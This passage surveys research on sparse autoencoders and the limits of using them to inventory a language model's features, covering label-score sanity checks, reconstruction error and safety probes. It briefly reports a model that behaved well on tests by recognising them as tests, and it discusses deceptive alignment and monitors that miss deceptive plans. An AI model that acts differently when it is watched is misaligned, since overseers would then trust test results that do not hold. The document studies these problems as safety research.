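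Changing the type of SAE can reduce the number of unstable latents but increase reconstruction error. At similar sparsity, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in an ordinary ReLU SAE, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE. However, the ReLU SAE left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for the TopK SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, so the stability in the trained model reflects something it learned. But some of the labels for the untrained model's latents still scored well.

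### High scores for nearly random dictionaries

Label scores have the same weakness in trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

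The team then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each latent's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents from each dictionary and used each label to classify 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent. The mean score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen dictionary and 0.90 for a fully trained one.

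This comparison is less damaging than it looks. The test measures whether a label predicts *when* a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn. The decoder had more freedom than "nearly frozen" suggests, too. A direction that just meets the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can choose $u$ to give the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. The result does show that a high label score is weak evidence that a latent's *direction* is right, which matters to anyone who wants to use the direction to change the model's behaviour.

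Another version is a harder test for labels, because it fixed the encoder at random and let the SAE learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7, so an auditor using that threshold would have counted them as labelled, although training had not chosen what they respond to. The SAE with entirely random weights that Paulo and colleagues tested scored much lower, so the figure depends on the set-up. It also comes from a single run. Some random combinations of activations evidently follow recognisable patterns in text, but that doesn't mean the model uses them as units.

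Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons. Their advantage was less consistent on tests of whether single latents track known concepts (21 of 30) and whether researchers can use latents to edit facts (20 of 30).

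### How labelling goes wrong

A low label score could mean that the latent has no pattern or that the labelling model missed it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to separate these cases and tests it on 16,384 latents from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each latent had labels from three language models and three scores per label. Three experts examined some of the latents, and a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the rest.

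In their final counts, the experts judged 45–51% of latents "well explained". They found no coherent pattern in another 43–46%, and a pattern that the labels missed in only 5–9%. On these figures, more than four fifths of the failures come from the latents rather than the labelling models, so better labelling models would help with only a small part of the remainder.

The percentages are rough, because each expert assigned only about 100 latents to a final category by hand. The classifier agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the researchers compiled with help from a language model, although that set was mostly difficult cases. "No coherent pattern" means only that an expert saw none in the passages. If a model had an internal variable like Smith's loop counter, the passages for that variable would look just as incoherent, and the experts would have put it in this category.

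A rule that used only automatic measures wrongly classified 58% of the patternless latents in the reference set as well explained. Checking latents one at a time can also miss problems with the dictionary. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each label seemed accurate, and an expert noticed the arbitrary division only by comparing the two. The experts classified between 18 and 57 latents as parts of such divisions, but probably missed many, since each found fewer than half of those in the reference set.

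People may also understand some latents that they can't easily put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this by leaving out labels. For each latent, they looked at five passages, four of which activated it, and tried to pick the one that didn't. On 56 latents from a small model, they were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They scored below 30% on only about one latent in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents correlated strongly with theirs (0.85), but people generally did better.

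So people can sometimes recognise a latent's pattern even when it has no label. However, the study didn't report how many of these latents would have had bad labels. Recognising which passages belong together is also easier than knowing what the latent does in the model, which an auditor needs to know to judge whether it is dangerous.

### What the labels can and can't establish

These findings make labels a weaker guide to which features a dictionary has captured. An unlabelled latent may be a fragment or a mixture of features that other latents represent well, so 100 unlabelled latents need not mean 100 hidden features. A dictionary can also have a good label for every latent and still lack most of the model's features. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, the dictionaries had as many latents as there were features, yet most of the dictionaries missed more than nine tenths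 of the features. Accurately describing when each latent was active would not have revealed that features were missing.

Even accurate labels may not combine as a reader would expect. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun with those active on the same noun after an adjective. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the adjective to add latents without switching any off. In SAEs for Gemma 3 270M, adding adjectives switched off some of the noun's original latents. The model may represent the noun differently in a longer phrase, but someone who reads the active labels as a complete list of what is present could fail to see that the phrase mentions a shovel.

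The main defense of SAEs is that individual latents have causal effects, as Cunningham and colleagues showed for their apostrophe latent and Templeton and colleagues for the secrecy latent. Good scores on random dictionaries don't refute these results. Korznikov and colleagues found that a soft-frozen dictionary could edit facts as well as a trained one (0.73 against 0.72), for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. But that test swaps a whole group of latents, which a separate training step selects, so it provides little evidence about any one of them.

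A causal effect shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that the direction is one of the model's own units. Strengthening a "blue square" latent would make a model write about blue squares even if the model represented only "blue" and "square". Causal tests can also miss true features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found in toy models that a latent can match a true feature's direction and still have no effect. This happened because two features pointed in opposite directions and the encoder passed only positive values. The paper also notes that researchers don't routinely run causal tests on each latent. Even if they did, the results would give no information about features with no latent.

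### What changes with neurons as the units

If dictionaries create much of the remainder, one option is to stop using them. Cammarata and Anthropic's researchers argued in late 2026 that individual MLP neurons are mostly understandable, and Arora and colleagues had already shown that a small set of neurons can explain a behaviour. Arora's team studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons themselves, and an explanation needed about 100 times as many coordinates as neurons.

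Using neurons instead of dictionary latents removes the parts of the remainder that come from training a dictionary. A list of neurons has no reconstruction error, and it doesn't depend on the random seed or sparsity penalty of a second training run.

A complete list of neurons can still lack entries for features that several neurons encode together. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require the model to work out which state a city is in and then name the state's capital. Small sets of neurons jointly encoded the step from city to state, so a list of neurons would include every member of these sets but have no entry for the step itself. An auditor would have to discover which neurons work together, and could miss a dangerous feature spread over several neurons even if each neuron had an accurate label.

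Some units also remain unexplained, and even neurons that people understand may have other uses. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function allows for minor ones. Anthropic's check for unrelated concepts relied on sampled text, which would be unlikely to include a use that occurs once in a billion tokens. Automatic labels also scored lower for neurons than for SAE latents in tests by Paulo and colleagues.

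A list of MLP neurons omits the attention layers, which would still need other units. If those units came from an SAE, that part of the model would again have reconstruction error and arbitrary divisions.

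## The view that safety work does not need a complete inventory

Some researchers accept that the unexplained latents rule out a complete inventory but think that safety work loses little without one. They use dictionaries to find particular things inside a model, then check each finding by other means. This can work even if only some of the latents are real, because unexplained latents elsewhere in a dictionary don't weaken a claim that the model contains a particular thing.

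### Dictionaries as tools for discovery

In *Position*, a June 2025 paper, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as the ones in news headlines that attract readers. Simpler methods have often beaten SAEs at tasks where the concept is already chosen, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model less sycophantic.

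Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. They used each label as a hypothesis about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than of those from methods without an SAE.

An unreliable latent does little harm here, because researchers can discard it once it has suggested a concept. Even if the latent was active on only half of the headlines that contain the concept, they can mark all of those headlines and test the correlation directly. A detector that relied on the latent would fail because it would miss the other half.

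This check can't reveal a concept that has no usable latent. A study of headlines would lose only one hypothesis, but someone trying to rule out a dangerous feature might miss that very feature. SAEs may also not be the only good tool for discovery. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) got similar results with simple methods when they looked for spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

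### Why Google DeepMind changed its priorities

In the 2025 post that also reported their work on dense latents, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They had tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The standard method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. The team compared probes on the full residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with probes limited to a few SAE latents.

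The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. They expected the SAE probes to generalize better to unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

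Instead, the full probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect. Probes with a single latent couldn't fit even the training data, and those with about 20 did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained probes on the SAE's entire reconstruction of the activations. These did only 0.002 worse than the full probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that the reconstruction error contained some information about harmful intent, and that losing it mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

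Smith and colleagues don't know why the latents fell short. Gemma may have no single feature for harmful intent, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. In a comment on the post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test completeness. He wrote that even if an SAE split the activations completely into understandable latents, a probe on a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. The team had also become unsure whether an ideal SAE should outperform an ordinary probe.

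The team also based its decision on disappointing results elsewhere, including attempts to steer models and remove knowledge from them. It kept SAEs for exploratory work. One of the latents that best separated the team's harmful prompts from its harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, which showed that only the harmless set contained questions.

By December 2025, the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the error in dictionaries "shows no signs of going away", and that the team couldn't tell what a lower but non-zero error would mean in practice. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on tests had fallen to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising them. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting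 prompts to find a direction related to this awareness. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and SAEs provided no better direction. So researchers who only partly understand a model can find that a safety test is misleading. The true rate could still differ from 8%, since the intervention only partly solved the problem.

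### Interpretability as one safeguard among several

Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, makes a broader argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Many people value interpretability because a deceptive model could presumably fake its words more easily than its internal workings. Nanda agrees that tests of behaviour have deep flaws but thinks interpretability has equally serious ones. One is the difficulty of proving a negative. Nanda asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could be sure it had no circuit for deception. They would learn little from failing to find such a circuit, though finding one would be informative.

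Nanda therefore doubts that current research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, where "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Interpretability could still be one safeguard among several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check on a model's internals misses 20% of deceptive plans and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 6% of plans get past both, but this rises to 20% if the monitor also misses every plan that the internal check misses.

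An internal check can be useful even if it is far from complete, provided it fails on different cases from the other safeguards. This may not hold for rare triggers, which dictionaries and ordinary testing both tend to miss.

A reader suggested running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the other 0.1%, along with any deceptive circuit in it. For a dictionary, this would mean replacing the activations with the contribution of the labelled latents. Nanda replied that SAE reconstructions could "smuggle in lots of things" through the exact strengths of latents, or through latents that don't mean what people think. A stricter definition of understanding might fix this, but many parts that make sense individually could still combine in unexpected ways. With current dictionaries, the proposal would also make the model worse.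 Even replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's full reconstruction raises the loss, and this proposal would leave out the unlabelled latents too.

### Inventories of a single domain

Listing every feature in one domain is a more modest aim than a complete inventory. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used SAEs at five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and labelled 1,758 safety-related latents covering pornography, politics, violence and terror.

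To find them, the team used 10,000 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained a sensitive concept, and a language model had rewritten the other to remove it. The team kept a latent if more than three quarters of the prompts that activated it contained the concept and it was active on more than a fifth of the prompts about that concept. The second condition excludes narrow latents. For example, a latent for one terrorist group would fail if the group appeared in only 5% of the prompts in its category.

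The number of latents also depends heavily on how many the SAE can use at once. The table gives results for SAEs with 20,480 latents each, all on the MLP output of one layer.

| Active latents per token | Squared error | Rise in loss | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 0.124 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 0.069 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 0.048 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 0.020 | 264 |
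| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0 |

The dictionary with the smallest reconstruction error contains no safety-related latents. With 2,000 active latents to rebuild a vector of 2,048 numbers, an SAE can copy almost any vector without separating it into concepts. A small error is therefore not evidence that the inventory of a domain is complete. The number of safety-related latents found is not evidence either, because nobody knows how many safety-related features the model has.

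Labels were imperfect even in this selected group. With the best of three labelling models, about 20% of labels had a correlation of 0.2 or less between predicted and real activity. Weng and colleagues considered a latent understandable above that level, which is a fairly lenient threshold.

The team also found a gap in the inventory's coverage of pornography. They asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and tracked three related latents. The model confidently identified onlyfans.com as an adult site, but those latents were barely active. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may use features they hadn't observed, or may only weakly associate the site with explicit content. They could notice the discrepancy because they already knew what the site was.

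Another approach is to train the dictionary on one subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's. The team also measured how much of the reconstruction error a linear function of the original activation could predict, and treated this part as a sign of features the dictionary had missed. Their SAEs left less of this linear error and less error overall, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear.

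O'Neill and colleagues conclude that domain-specific SAEs of reasonable size "can truly learn all required features" for a domain, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The error measures are averages, so omitting a rare medical concept could barely change them. The conclusion also assumes that the nonlinear error contains no features that matter. About 94% of the examples come from one collection of medical entrance-exam questions, so even a complete inventory for this text might omit features that the model uses when a worried patient asks for advice.

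### Whether a smaller inventory has the same problem

Restricting the domain does help a dictionary include rare concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency reached about one divided by the number of live latents. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, and only in a domain that makes up 1% of that text. Within that domain, it occurs once in 10 million tokens. If the Sonnet rule holds there, a dictionary trained on the domain with 12 million live latents would probably include the concept, whereas one trained on ordinary text would need about a billion. The SAE would still need enough examples to learn from, and the medical dataset, with about 50 million tokens, would contain this concept only about five times.

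Unlabelled latents are harder to confine to one domain, because researchers normally use a latent's label to decide which domain it belongs to. Any unlabelled latent could be related to violence, so an inventory of violence-related features has to account for all of them, not just a proportional share. Paired prompts like those in *Safe-SAIL* partly solve this, because researchers can use them to test directly whether a latent responds to violence, even if it has no label. If a latent stays inactive on thousands of varied prompts about violence, an auditor has some reason to exclude it. But the latent might still respond to something the prompts omit, and the test can't detect a feature that has no latent.

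Some dangers, such as deception, also aren't confined to one subject. Text about explosives is fairly easy to collect, but a model could deceive someone while discussing medicine, code or train times. Weng and colleagues say that their database doesn't cover deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Limited inventories are therefore better suited to finding a model's knowledge of a subject than its goals.

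### Dangers that nobody expects

People who want a complete inventory can reply that partial methods mostly find dangers that someone has already thought of. Elhage and colleagues wanted a full list partly because it would reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. By contrast, Weng and colleagues chose their four domains in advance, and DeepMind's probes needed examples of harmful prompts. Even the "unknown" concepts in *Position* are usually answers to a question someone had already asked, such as what attracts readers.

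Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related case for looking inside models in a 2025 essay. Jailbreaks can currently be found only by experiment. Amodei suggested that interpretability might let developers block all of them systematically, which a partial list of known jailbreaks can't guarantee. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao also defends full understanding as a goal and cites progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce parts of a network's behaviour. That progress is a reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence that labelled dictionaries are close to complete.

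Partial methods do produce surprises, however. *Position* describes how researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. When the model had finished a first line ending in "grab it" but had not yet started the second, a latent for "rabbit" was already active. Further interventions confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. In another case, researchers used SAEs to study the human preference data that developers use to train chat models, and found that raters often favoured toxic responses. Discoveries like these do not show how much else remains to be found.

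Marks thinks that unanticipated problems account for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value, and that more of it comes from cases where developers know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its user believes will give the same answers whenever the two beliefs agree. Inspecting the models' internals might distinguish them even if developers couldn't find questions that the models answer differently. Marks also thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. But Marks accepts that anyone who hoped SAEs would lead to enumerative safety has good reason to reconsider.

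For now, supporters of partial and complete methods can make much the same claims about a real model. Both can say that a particular latent affects its behaviour, or what share of harmful prompts a probe caught in a particular test. They can also report how often investigators find the hidden goal in audits of models with planted objectives. Neither side can conclude from this evidence that a model has no feature for deception.

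A complete inventory of a model's features would support the claim that the model has no dangerous ones, provided researchers could also show that nothing was missing from the inventory. Supporters of partial methods don't need to make that claim, but they do need other safeguards to limit the damage if an internal check misses something.

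## What the reconstruction error contains and whether behaviour depends on it

An inventory has no entry for the reconstruction error, which is a different vector for every token. Unlike an unlabelled latent, the error has no single direction that researchers can study and no set of passages that activate it. If it consists of features that a larger dictionary would learn, the inventory is missing those features, but if the SAE's own mistakes produce it, it may reveal little about the model.

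Even very large dictionaries leave a nontrivial error. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The OpenAI team also found that the error shrinks as dictionaries grow but seems to level off above zero.

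### Splitting the error in two

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error of 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and ignored the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. They fitted regressions on 150,000 of the about 247,000 remaining activations and tested them on the rest.

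The first regression predicts the error's squared length from the activation $x$ alone. Engels and colleagues report that it explained 70 to 95% of the variance, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the number of active latents, did much worse in most layers.

The second regression tries to predict the whole error vector $e(x)$. It finds the matrix $B$ and offset $c$ that make $Bx + c$ as close as possible to $e(x)$ on average, which splits the error into two parts:

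$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx + c}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x) - (Bx + c)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. It accounted for less in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents per token.

Gemma Scope's SAE reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, but this shrinkage alone does not explain the linear error. If the regression were only stretching the reconstructions back, the linear error would point in nearly the same direction as $x$, with a cosine close to 1. The measured cosine was about 0.5.

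In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents per token stayed the same. An example with invented numbers shows how this fits with the falling percentages. Suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the activation's variance unexplained and the regression predicts half of that, so the nonlinear error is 15% of the activation's variance. If a larger dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and the regression predicts a quarter of that, the nonlinear error is still 15%. All of the improvement comes from the linear error, which falls from 15% to 5%.

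In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionary width increased. They consider this result uncertain because Gemma Scope has few dictionaries at those layers.

Larger dictionaries also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well. A second, larger dictionary trained to check the first is therefore likely to do poorly on many of the same tokens.

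### Why linear error suggests missing features

Suppose an activation contains two features in perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, with strengths $a$ and $b$, so that $x = au + bv$. The dictionary copies the first feature perfectly but has no latent for the second. The error is then $bv$. Because $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, $b$ is just the dot product $v \cdot x$, so

$$e(x) = bv = v\,(v \cdot x)$$

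This is a linear function of $x$, and the regression would predict it exactly.

The error on a feature that the dictionary *has* learned can be partly nonlinear. Because of the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, this error rises with the feature's strength until it reaches $\lambda/2$, then stays flat, so no straight line fits it exactly if the strength varies.

Engels and colleagues model the error as having three sources: features without a latent, mistakes that the SAE introduces, and a "dense" component, which is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. They suggest that linear error is mostly missing features and the dense component, and that nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's mistakes.

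They tested the method on artificial activations with known contents. They treated one SAE's output as a real activation, passed it through the SAE again, and hid some of the latents to imitate missing features. They also added noise to the activation to imitate the dense component, and to the reconstruction to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates of the dense component and the mistakes correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. However, the method failed on activations made from random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged much like the SAE's latents.

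Even if the model is right, linear error doesn't show how many features are missing. In the example above, the regression works equally well whether $b$ is zero on most tokens or varies on every token, so it can't distinguish a missing feature from a dense signal with its own direction. Engels and colleagues' extrapolation for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B suggests that some linear error would remain however wide the dictionary became. In their model, this remaining error comes from the dense component.

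Nonlinear error may also contain features. When there are more features than dimensions, no linear map can recover every feature exactly, so part of a missing feature's contribution can end up in the nonlinear error. Rare features are a particular problem because a feature active on one token in a billion would almost certainly not appear among the 150,000 activations used to fit the regression.

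Researchers know some of what the activations of a chess-playing model should contain. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that tested how well individual SAE latents identified properties of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, while linear probes on the full activations scored 0.98. Combining several latents to reconstruct the board raised the dictionaries' score to 0.85. So linear probes can find information that no single latent isolates, but some of this information is spread over several latents rather than lost to the reconstruction error.

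### How different the two parts are

If linear error contains more missing features than nonlinear error does, the two should behave differently in experiments. Engels and colleagues tried three.

They first applied the size test to each part separately. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular features with unit directions $y_i$, each either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$. Its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. This equals the vector's dot product with $\sum_i s_i y_i$, summed over all features, so a linear probe can predict the squared length perfectly. If a vector is instead noise that is equally likely to point either way along any direction, a linear probe can't predict its length at all, because $n$ and $-n$ have the same length but opposite dot products with any probe. The size of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict than that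 of the linear error, which fits the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer features.

Engels and colleagues next trained new SAEs on the errors themselves. They took the errors from a 16,384-latent dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in size, and trained one SAE on each part using about 100 million tokens. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. Across 1,000 latents from each SAE, labels also scored about 5 percentage points higher for the linear error.

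Both differences go in the expected direction, but they are small. The new SAE explained 46% of the linear error, and one might expect more if that error were mostly a sparse sum of features. It explained 41% of the nonlinear error, and one might expect far less if that error contained almost no features. Some of that 41% could be noise, because a large dictionary will usually have a few directions that happen to line up with any vector. The label scores aren't conclusive, since Korznikov and colleagues obtained high scores from dictionaries with partly random weights. The experiment supports a difference of degree between the two errors, but it doesn't justify treating the linear error as features and the nonlinear error as noise.

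The last of the three tests measured how each part of the error affects the model's predictions. Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss, so Engels and colleagues added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and measured how much of the increase this removed. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slightly larger reduction than expected from the linear part. An auditor therefore can't assume that the nonlinear error has no effect on the model's predictions. However, these results are averages over ordinary text at one layer, and they don't show which behaviours depend on either part.

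### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

Some of the SAE's mistakes could come from its encoder, which selects the active latents in a single step. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for a better combination of the same number of latents. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. If the nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's mistakes, most of them probably come from the dictionary's directions or its limit on active latents rather than from a weak encoder.

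A lower reconstruction error wouldn't necessarily mean that the dictionary had found more features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a benchmark with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. A related search method reconstructed the data well but scored poorly on recovering the features, because it used the overlaps between the true directions without learning the directions themselves.

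Engels and colleagues had more success using SAEs from neighbouring parts of the model. The outputs of the three SAEs that feed into layer 20 (for the previous residual stream, the attention heads and the MLP) each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer's own SAE output predicted about 50%, partly because the error is calculated from that output. Information from earlier layers can therefore fill in some of what one dictionary misses, though most of the error remains.

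### Results from other dictionaries

O'Neill and colleagues made the same split at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Their medical SAEs left less linear error than Gemma Scope's, and the size of the error was harder to predict from the activation. This fits the view that linear error contains features a broader dictionary had no room for.

They also report more nonlinear error, which they interpret to mean that the error is smaller and what remains is more purely nonlinear. But their formula measures nonlinear error as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error's. If the reported figures follow that formula, the total error fell while the nonlinear part grew in absolute terms. Training on a narrow domain would then have removed linear error and added some nonlinear error, which is harder to reconcile with their conclusion that such SAEs can learn every feature a domain requires.

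Researchers often call the unexplained part of a model "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that figures for it measure different things. Some measure the share of activation variance that a dictionary omits, some the share of influence that passes through the error in a particular computation, and others the share of prompts for which an explanation works. Even variance figures depend on what the total includes. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations can make a large error look small. A 15% nonlinear error therefore doesn't mean that a dictionary explains 85% of the model's behaviour.

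### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

Any change to an activation can damage a model's predictions, so a rise in loss alone is not evidence that the error contains something important. A fairer test compares the loss from the SAE's reconstruction with the loss from another vector at the same distance from the original activation.

In 2024 one researcher replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the originals. Over 2 million tokens of text, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence. The ratio stayed above two when only one token's activation was replaced, and the reconstructions' slightly shorter length didn't explain the gap. For attention outputs the ratio was lower, between 0.9 and 1.7. The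 researcher called the errors "pathological" and suggested that SAEs might be missing important parts of the model's representations.

Comparing an SAE error with a random vector of the same length depends heavily on how the random vector is chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that activations have 1,000 dimensions but the model responds to changes in only 100 of them. A vector in a random direction has on average a tenth of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. An SAE error of the same length that lies entirely within those dimensions has ten times as much squared length there. A realistic comparison needs random vectors drawn from the directions in which activations normally vary.

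*Interim research report* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports that moving real activations towards other real activations changed GPT-2's output more than moving them in random directions did. But Daniel Lee's 2024 write-up of the follow-up experiments explains a flaw in the baseline. The direction of movement was calculated by subtracting the original activation, so the size of the effect depended partly on that subtraction. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report saying he had become less confident in this result.

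*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) replaced the flawed baseline with one that doesn't use the original activation. Against this baseline, the SAE errors no longer had a pathologically high effect. The original measurements may well be correct, but they don't show that SAE errors are especially harmful compared with other realistic changes of the same size.

This weakens one argument that the error must contain something special. The error could still be harmful. It could also still contain missing features, because those features would also lie in directions where activations normally vary. The experiments also use GPT-2, a small, old model, and measure average effects on general text.

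### Error nodes in a grammar circuit

Studying one task in detail gives more direct evidence. Researchers sometimes draw the circuit for a task as a graph whose nodes are SAE latents and whose edges show how strongly the latents influence one another. The latents don't reproduce the whole activation, so each place in the graph also has an "error node" that holds the rest. Error nodes keep the graph's output equal to the model's, but nobody knows what they represent.

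One group of researchers investigated error nodes in a circuit that Gemma 2 2B uses for grammar. The model sees sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and has to continue with a verb that agrees with "girls" rather than "assistants". Let $m$ be the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The researchers measured how much of the model's performance a circuit $C$ preserves with

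$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's result and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every node set to its average value over the dataset. This measure, called faithfulness, is 1 if the circuit does as well as the model and 0 if it does no better than the averages.

The faithfulness ratio can become enormous on prompts where the model itself scored the right verb barely higher than the wrong one, because the denominator is then close to zero. Removing these prompts left 16,433 of about 50,500. On the remaining prompts, an example circuit with about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.53, compared with 0.83 before the filtering. The circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

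The researchers then set the residual-stream error nodes at the last word to their average values in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, even though the latents were not held fixed. Without the prompt-specific information in the error, the model lost nearly all of its ability to choose the right verb.

To find out where this information went, they kept the errors at their average values but restored about 25 important latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal activations. Faithfulness rose to roughly 0.8. Restoring latents in layers 16 and 17 had little effect by itself. Much of the damage therefore seems to have passed through latents that the dictionary already contains, including one for plural subjects. The error nodes in earlier layers apparently help the model compute these latents.

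The errors mattered across many layers. Removing them from a few neighbouring early or middle layers did only mild damage, though apparently more than removing latents of similar estimated importance. Removing the errors from layers 11 to 18 together reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

The researchers' preferred explanation for the error nodes was that the model builds up the plural-subject feature over several layers, and that the intermediate steps aren't recognisable features in any single layer. The more obvious explanation is that the error nodes contain missing features, but the researchers found it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss the same ones when verb agreement is so common in ordinary text. A dictionary that spans several layers might capture the intermediate steps, but their attempt to train one produced too many dead latents to be useful.

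When the researchers replaced the error with the error from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number, the model shifted towards the other verb form. This counts against a reader's suggestion that removing the error simply gives later layers an unnatural input they can't process. An unnatural input might make the model worse at grammar, but it probably wouldn't favour the verb form that suits the other sentence. The researchers hadn't separated the linear and nonlinear errors, so they couldn't tell which part carried the information.

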